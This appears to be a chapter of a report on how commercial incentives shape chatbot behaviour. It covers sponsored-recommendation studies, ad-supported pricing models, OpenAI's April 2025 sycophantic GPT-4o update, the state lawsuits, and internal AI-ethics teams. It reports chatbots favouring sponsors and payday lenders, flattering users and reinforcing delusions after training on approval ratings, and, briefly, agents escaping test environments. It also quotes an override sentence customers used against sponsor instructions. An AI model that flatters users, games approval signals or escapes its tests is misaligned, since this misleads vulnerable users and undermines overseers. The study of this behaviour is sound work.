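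*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only the OpenAI models had also been in the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. In the payday loan test, the open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

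The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies to the flight test, and when Maier and colleagues gave the same replies from the open models to three different judging models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. An error in their first attempt had produced a rate below 5%. The payday loan figures don't depend on a judging model, because the researchers searched the replies for the names of lenders and types of loan, but this method also counts the occasional reply that warns against them.

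Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short sentence to their request.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
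| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The title credits the table, but the most effective sentence also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone did nearly as well with the open models. Customers who say exactly what they want leave the model little room to favour the sponsor. Being specific is good practice, but it only helps people who already suspect a conflict of interest. The researchers did not try the sentences in the payday loan test, and they doubt that such tactics would help someone in that position, who isn't comparing products.

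Both studies introduced the sponsor through the prompt. They show how already trained models respond when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but neither shows that advertising revenue has influenced how any company trains its models. Wu and colleagues list reward models as another way to introduce a sponsor, but they did not test it.

A preference for sponsors is easier to remove when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from the reward. An operator can delete an instruction in a prompt, and a customer can often override it. If ad revenue had shaped the reward, the preference would be part of the model, with no instruction to delete or override. Even when asked for a neutral table, the model might leave out a rival or describe it less warmly. One way to look for this would be to put the same shopping questions, with no sponsor in the prompt, to versions of a model from before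 and after the company started selling ads. A shift in recommendations towards advertisers and away from similar companies that don't advertise would suggest that ad revenue had influenced the training.

### How advertising can help users

Ji and colleagues make the best case that advertising can be good for users. They analyse a mathematical model in which a single company sets the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. They assume that better answers cost more to produce and that ads make the service less useful, either by distorting the advice or by making people trust it less and tell the chatbot less.

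Without ads, such a company has a reason to give some people nothing. If it offered a good cheap plan, customers who now pay for the expensive plan would switch to it. The company weighs this loss using what economists call the virtual value of a customer:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here θ is how much a customer values quality, F(θ) is the share of customers who value it no more than that, and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ. A company that relies on subscriptions alone provides no useful service to anyone whose virtual value, v(θ), is below zero. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, v(θ) = 2θ − 1, so the company would leave out the lower half of potential customers even though they would value the service.

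Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve some of those people, which supports Altman's argument about access. But when the company offers plans with some ads alongside plans with none, it makes the middle plans worse than they would have been without advertising. People on the ad-free plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Some of the people on the plans with the most ads benefit, while people on the middle and ad-free plans lose.

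The model also suggests that a complete ban on ads may not be the best policy. In some of the settings Ji and colleagues examine, consumers as a group do best under a moderate cap, which keeps some of the revenue that pays for the free service while limiting the damage to it. In the United States, Senator Markey has proposed a narrower ban on chatbot advertising aimed at minors.

These results assume a monopoly, and competition might hold prices down. They also assume that people notice when a plan serves them less well and choose accordingly. That is reasonable for slow answers or an intrusive banner, but much less so for flattery. Cheng's participants rated the version that made them less willing to repair their relationships higher, so they would have chosen the worse plan.

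A cap on advertising also limits only the number of ads people see, so a company could comply with it and still train its model on revenue from the remaining ads. Preventing that would take a separate rule to keep advertising data away from the staff who build the reward and choose between model versions. The company would have to record every signal in R, with its weight and scale, and let an outsider check the list.

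## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: usage figures against reviewers' doubts

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a company training a chatbot on its users' approval. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed many of its staff. The company said the update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

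OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had expected, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes how the company makes such an update. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

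For the April update, engineers wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One adjustment was a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

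Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI didn't publish the weights on its reward signals or explain what the primary signal measured, so outsiders can't work out how much the balance between signals changed, though a small change in weights can be enough for flattering responses to score highest. The company also saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

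Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal was then too easy for the chatbot to exploit. He also reports that the researcher John Schulman suspects sycophancy arises when the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. Unlike an annotator rating the same advice, a café owner has a stake in hearing that their plan is brilliant.

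### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI listed four kinds of check that it ran before releasing a model.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it fitted the Model Spec | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
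| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to release |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

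The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, the thumbs ratings that engineers had just trained the model to earn. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether the model had become less honest in order to please users. Only the expert testers could have noticed that, and they had no measurements to support their impression.

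OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because some testers had doubts. It released the model because trial users had reacted well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

### What employees told the New York Times

The New York Times published a more detailed account in November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

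Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. The company picked the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested them on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley recalled that this was "controversial at the time" because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

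A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team had found that HH felt off because it praised the user too readily and did too much to keep the conversation going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on several points.

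| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What testers objected to | Some worried more about tone and style; sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | The Model Behavior team discussed sycophancy in a Slack channel |
| What the A/B test found | Users liked the model | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| What went wrong in training | Several changes combined, with user feedback probably adding to the effect | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
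| What users got after the rollback | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic |
| How OpenAI announced the update | It made no proactive announcement, because it expected a subtle change | Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on X, praising its intelligence and personality |

The disagreement about the testers matters most. Both statements could be true, because a conversation on Slack is not a formal test report. But if the team was already discussing sycophancy before the launch, its objection was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Whoever decided to launch may have known what the problem was, not just that a few colleagues had a bad feeling. The newspaper didn't publish the messages, so it is hard to tell how clearly the team explained its objection, or to whom.

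OpenAI's account of the return rate is more incomplete than contradictory. The company listed usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures but did not say how HH had performed on them. Altman's post on X supports the newspaper on the rollback. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those would include GG.

### What vocal users corrected and what they missed

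People who trust competition to keep AI companies honest can point to the speed of the rollback. No regulator had to act, and few public authorities could have corrected a product that quickly. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH and complained immediately. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, two days after Altman's announcement, the company had decided to withdraw HH.

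However, these users were reacting to a sudden change they found absurd and annoying. GG had been in use for about a month without OpenAI having to withdraw it, and OpenAI went back to it partly to keep its improvements in maths, science and coding. The complaints therefore removed the more obviously flattering model, but hundreds of millions of people were still using one that flattered them in less obvious ways.

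Complaints did even less to protect the people at greatest risk, who were often enjoying the conversation. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

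Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, since some people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI responded to the mockery within days, but it didn't replace GPT-4o as the default with a less validating model until August, five months after the first emails.

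These people would not have stood out in the usage figures. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It made the estimate after releasing the safer model, and the estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. In a trial with 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. If all seven came back every day and talked for hours, they would slightly raise the return rate, and the company would count them as very satisfied customers.

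OpenAI had evidence that heavy use of ChatGPT was not always a good sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Still, a company can't take frequent use as proof that its product is good for users.

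Lawsuits can eventually make a company pay for harm that its usage figures don't measure. Five wrongful death suits were pending against OpenAI by November 2025. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. But this pressure starts only after someone has been hurt and a lawyer has taken the case.

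### What OpenAI changed, and whether it held

OpenAI made its first promises in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement on 29 April. It said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is an improvement only if the company can tell satisfaction from habit, because someone who returns to a flattering chatbot every day for six months would look satisfied either way.

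OpenAI's promises of 2 May were more useful. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also agreed to accept testers' impressions as a reason to stop. It planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

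The sycophancy test was overdue, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But OpenAI's promise about testers probably matters more, because a new test catches only faults that someone has already thought of, and the next fault may again first appear as a tester's feeling that something is off.

There is good evidence that the models improved. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford University psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised its specific advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.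 OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. In February 2026 it retired several variants of GPT-4o, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

It is less clear that the company changed how it responds to pressure for growth. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October 2025, Altman was ready to accommodate them, writing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users got a choice of personalities, including a friendly one.

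The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI could have reached its growth target without changing the reward signal, for example with a faster app or a better image generator, and the newspaper didn't report that anyone loosened a sycophancy test to meet it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. A month earlier, it had also added the Model Spec section that limits the pursuit of its own interests. Still, by setting this target, OpenAI defined success for its staff as more people returning each day, one of the measures on which HH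 had beaten its rivals.

### An honest error or ethics capture?

The stated aim, which is the first question in the working definition, is clear in this case because OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy. The second question is how the company loosened the criterion or its enforcement. The rule stayed the same, but training weakened the signal that had enforced it, the release process had no test for it, and OpenAI overrode the testers who might have enforced it using their own judgment. OpenAI chose to override the testers, but it probably didn't foresee that training would weaken the signal.

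The question about commercial interest is harder to answer, and Lambert makes the best case for an honest error. He estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. Researchers build careers on improving measurable results and feel uneasy about stopping a launch on a hunch. He has talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several labs, and he reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Longer conversations also use more of OpenAI's computing power. He acknowledges that some respected people in the field think the change was intentional and that only the backlash ended it, but he thinks they are mistaking a simple training and evaluation error for malice.

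Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* gives a commercial explanation, in which OpenAI put more weight on user satisfaction and so optimised for immediate gratification despite the potential harm. The brief also notes that in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and that OpenAI launched another model, GPT-4.1, before publishing its safety report. These events suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, but they don't explain why it preferred HH to the other candidates.

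The return rate is better evidence, and it is compatible with what Lambert heard. Retention can shape a model through the choice between versions, even if the people who train it never think about retention. Suppose engineers make twenty versions with slightly different recipes, and the company releases whichever one brings back the most users. It will tend to pick a version that flatters, even if nobody put usage into the reward. This selection is a further round of optimisation, and the company repeats it with every update.

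Most plausibly, OpenAI made an honest mistake in training, then released the update over the doubts of people who had noticed the mistake because the usage figures were favorable and had obvious commercial value. That would be a fairly weak case of ethics capture at the release decision. User preferences are also a reasonable measure of helpfulness, and a manager could have relied on them in good faith. The case would be stronger if the Slack messages described the problem clearly and the decision-makers had read them.

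OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence about its motives. It went back to GG to keep the technical gains, knowingly tolerating a fault, since Altman publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. But OpenAI then made GPT-5 less validating, which some customers resented. A company that cared only about return rates would have had little reason to do that, unless it feared lawsuits more.

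The dated messages from the Slack channel and the A/B results for the versions that OpenAI rejected would help settle the matter. If one of those versions had satisfied the testers and scored as well as HH on everything except daily return, the choice of HH would be hard to defend as a measurement error.

### The attorneys general's suits

State governments are now suing OpenAI over some of the same conduct, and the suits could reveal such records. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming both the company and Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it. It describes sycophancy as a feature the company designed to draw people into longer conversations "regardless of truth or safety". According to the state, those conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive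 subscriptions.

Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, who allegedly spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurances that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The state alleges that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to keep developing his theory, and that he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and reportedly found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

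These allegations describe a commercial benefit from sycophancy but offer weak evidence of intent. The state quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, but the company made that admission while withdrawing the update as a mistake. The factual allegations leave out the A/B test and the return rates, which would better support the state's argument. Florida also treats GPT-4o as a single model. It lists Adam Raine among users of the version with enhanced sycophancy, but according to the complaint's dates, he died at least nine days before OpenAI began to release HH. He may have been using GG, which would make the decision to restore that version look worse.

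Most of the suit rests on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A practice is deceptive under the act if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. In other counts, the state alleges that offering features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" was unfair, and that the company was negligent. The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

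This legal theory resembles the test for ethics capture, because both judge a company by its own public statements. But Florida doesn't have to prove that a commercial interest influenced the training. It could win by showing that a statement about safety was misleading, whatever the reason the model flattered people. The theory may also discourage openness, because a company that publishes fewer promises and admissions gives its opponents less to quote.

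Other states were already investigating. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported the inquiry on 13 June, and OpenAI said it was cooperating. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that 42 states were involved and that the subjects of the inquiry included memory, an agreeable tone and features that encourage engagement. New York's demand for documents specifically covers sycophancy, according to The Innovation Attorney.

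On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust with a chatbot that reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits do not amount to eight independent investigations.

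As in Florida, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

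OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The statement covers the product's current safeguards but doesn't explain how the company chose its reward signals in 2025. In three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That defence might defeat a claim of faulty design, but it doesn't address a claim that the company misled consumers.

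None of the states' cases has produced a reported ruling on whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic. A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). By early December, no decision on that request had been reported.

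## Ethics principles, boards and teams inside the company

Some of OpenAI's staff felt something was wrong with the April 2025 update before any user complained, but they couldn't stop it. AI companies publish ethical principles, consult advisory boards, employ ethics and safety teams, and sometimes write a public purpose into their legal structure, all of which is supposed to give such objections influence. A company can do all of this and still train and release its models much as it would have anyway. The effect of these arrangements depends largely on whether anyone involved can stop a release, who appoints and pays them, and what happens when they object.

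### Published principles

Principles are the cheapest of these measures. Steinhoff cites a count of 167 AI ethics guidelines worldwide by early 2020 and a survey of 211 software companies, published that year, that found such guidelines had no notable effect on practice. The survey predates ChatGPT, and a behaviour specification can affect a model more directly than those guidelines could, because a company can give it to a model that judges outputs or write tests from it.

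The older guidelines also covered a narrow range of subjects. Hagendorff, whose 2020 analysis Steinhoff draws on, found that they concentrated on accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers had or could develop technical fixes. They almost never discussed care, help or welfare, which matter a great deal when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night.

A company can drop an ethics principle without overruling anyone. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that commitment, citing global competition for AI leadership. The employees had won a policy change that lasted almost seven years, but Google could still reverse it on its own.

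### Advisory boards

An advisory board at least has members who can object. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. Google chose the members, who were to meet four times that year and had no power over products. Thousands of employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have taken its advice.

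Axon makes Taser weapons and police body cameras. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway after a school shooting in Texas, and nine board members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The board had no veto, but its members were well known and could embarrass the company by leaving. That kind of influence works best on a product the public can easily picture, and it would be much harder to cause a scandal over the weight on a reward signal.

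OpenAI created a council of eight experts on well-being and AI in October 2025. The company said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, as is normal with an advisory board.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Ethics and safety teams are more directly involved in training than any board. The company hires and pays their members and sets their budgets. Many of these teams can advise product managers but not overrule them.

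For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle their company's ethical problems. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people should be left to decide, that technology can fix social problems, and that the market determines what a company can do. These beliefs make it much easier to offer engineers a checklist than to tell them not to build something. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, Moss and Metcalf also described these employees as torn between outside pressure to respond to ethical crises and the internal logic of their companies.

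In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers who were supposed to bring ethics into product development. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices that product teams had little reason to adopt. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, summarise the barriers the study found: product launches took precedence, ethics was hard to quantify, and companies reorganised their teams so often that knowledge got lost. Ali and colleagues also found that workers who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

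Ethics is hard to quantify, which puts these workers at a serious disadvantage in release decisions. OpenAI's testers had the same problem in April 2025, when they had only their impressions to weigh against good usage figures.

Wang and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies to give responsible AI more priority. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in industries including healthcare, finance, manufacturing and social media. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products, and four were managers or executives. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into six kinds of motive, including regulation, company culture and how easy a measure was to carry out.

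All 16 participants mentioned the fear of bad publicity. Several kept a list of other companies' failures to use in internal arguments, and one called this the most effective thing they had done. Another explained that even a weak lawsuit is frightening, because it may force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. Good publicity mattered much less, although one organisation tried to live up to an ethics award it had won.

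Fear of publicity could also limit ethics work, as at one participant's company, which was working on responsible AI but avoided doing anything visible in case journalists criticised the attempt. The boom in generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but participants disagreed that it had strengthened their position. One said that the business side had gained more momentum than the ethics side.

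Ethics staff tend to succeed when they can present an ethical problem as a business risk. This tactic is sensible and probably works well when a chatbot insults customers, but it works badly when the chatbot flatters them, because the harm is profitable and few customers complain. Ethics capture is most likely in cases like this, where ethics staff have the least influence.

All three studies rely mainly on what people say about their own work, and many participants in the 2024 study worked for companies that don't build chatbots. None of the researchers compared a model trained with an ethics team's advice to one trained without it. Having a senior ethicist doesn't guarantee an objection either, since Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

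### Teams that companies broke up

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. The company fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021 and put its work on responsible AI under a new head the same month. In 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that helped product designers apply its ethical principles, but kept a separate office that writes the company's rules for responsible AI. Both companies still had people working on ethics afterwards, but Google had lost critics of its research plans and Microsoft had lost a team that worked alongside its designers.

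OpenAI's superalignment team is the clearest example of a team that was promised a lot but had little control over its resources. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, which worked on how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and several more safety researchers left in the following months.

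OpenAI had stated an ethical aim and committed a specific share of its computing power to it, but apparently delivered a tenth of that share or less. This looks like ethics capture if OpenAI gave the computing power to commercial products instead, which is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it. They also don't show how OpenAI trained ChatGPT at the time, because the team was working on a different problem.

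### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against a public benefit named in its charter, whereas directors of an ordinary company mainly serve its shareholders.

The law gives directors a good defence if they choose candour over revenue, but few people can force them to choose it. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A café owner who lost money after a chatbot praised a bad plan would have no claim on this ground. A company can also give up its public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped the status by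 May 2024 without announcing it.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have added stronger safeguards. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and gained the right to elect a growing part of its board, up to a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees have no direct say over training, but directors they elect could replace a chief executive who ignored the company's constitution for Claude.

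OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This is formally the strongest of the internal powers over release described here. But the foundation and the company started out with nearly the same directors, and it is unclear whether anyone would treat a flattering chatbot as a safety question before it had hurt someone.

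OpenAI's history also shows that formal power may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 the directors of its non-profit parent used their greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that most employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He did, and more business-minded directors replaced most of the old board.

Those employees had a financial reason to want stability, because many were about to sell shares at a high price. They also had a respectable reason, since the board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid but had given no examples. According to Tech Brew, a later independent investigation into the allegations produced no written report.

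### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

When internal measures fail, employees can leave and say why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In Coxon's view, researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

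Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it had no plan so far for aligning AI much smarter than people and was not clearly on course to find one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that other important staff still at Anthropic also publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations of this kind.

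Three weeks later David Robinson left OpenAI and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. He respected his former colleagues, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants and aviation, which use several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He later told Simon (2026) that the culture at OpenAI was broken, as reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

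OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving how it monitors models in use. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The reply addresses the incidents, but not really the complaint about speed.

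Both men gave up good jobs, which is a reason to believe they were sincere. They describe commercial competition overriding caution, which supports part of the case for ethics capture. Robinson's description of a company organised around launches matches what Ali and colleagues heard from ethics staff elsewhere.

But neither resignation is much evidence about feedback training. Coxon worked on pretraining, the phase before anyone rates a model's answers. Robinson saw the release process up close, but his published complaint is about security and testing. Neither is reported to have named a rating guideline the company loosened or a reward signal it added to make money. Even Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising, predicted a change rather than documenting one that had already happened. Resignations are also a biased sample, because employees who think their company is behaving well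 rarely explain publicly why they stay.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety teams there are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. The letter was also openly a recruitment appeal. Bengio wanted safety-minded people to join non-profit efforts like LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to that work.

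Bengio conceded that employees have reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can also shape the product directly. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). If everyone with his concerns refused such jobs, the company would still need a constitution, and someone less concerned would write it.

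Internal staff have sometimes changed products. In 2021, after users complained that Twitter's photo previews favoured white faces, the company's machine learning ethics team tested the cropping algorithm and found a modest bias towards white people and towards women. Twitter published the results and stopped cropping most photos automatically. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools for inferring people's emotions from their faces, after a review led by its responsible AI office. In the same week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests.

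Microsoft and OpenAI offer better evidence than Twitter that internal staff can win even when following their advice costs the company money. Microsoft gave up a product that some customers were using, and OpenAI postponed revenue from an important new model. Twitter's change probably cost it very little, and it laid off nearly the whole ethics team after Musk bought it in 2022.

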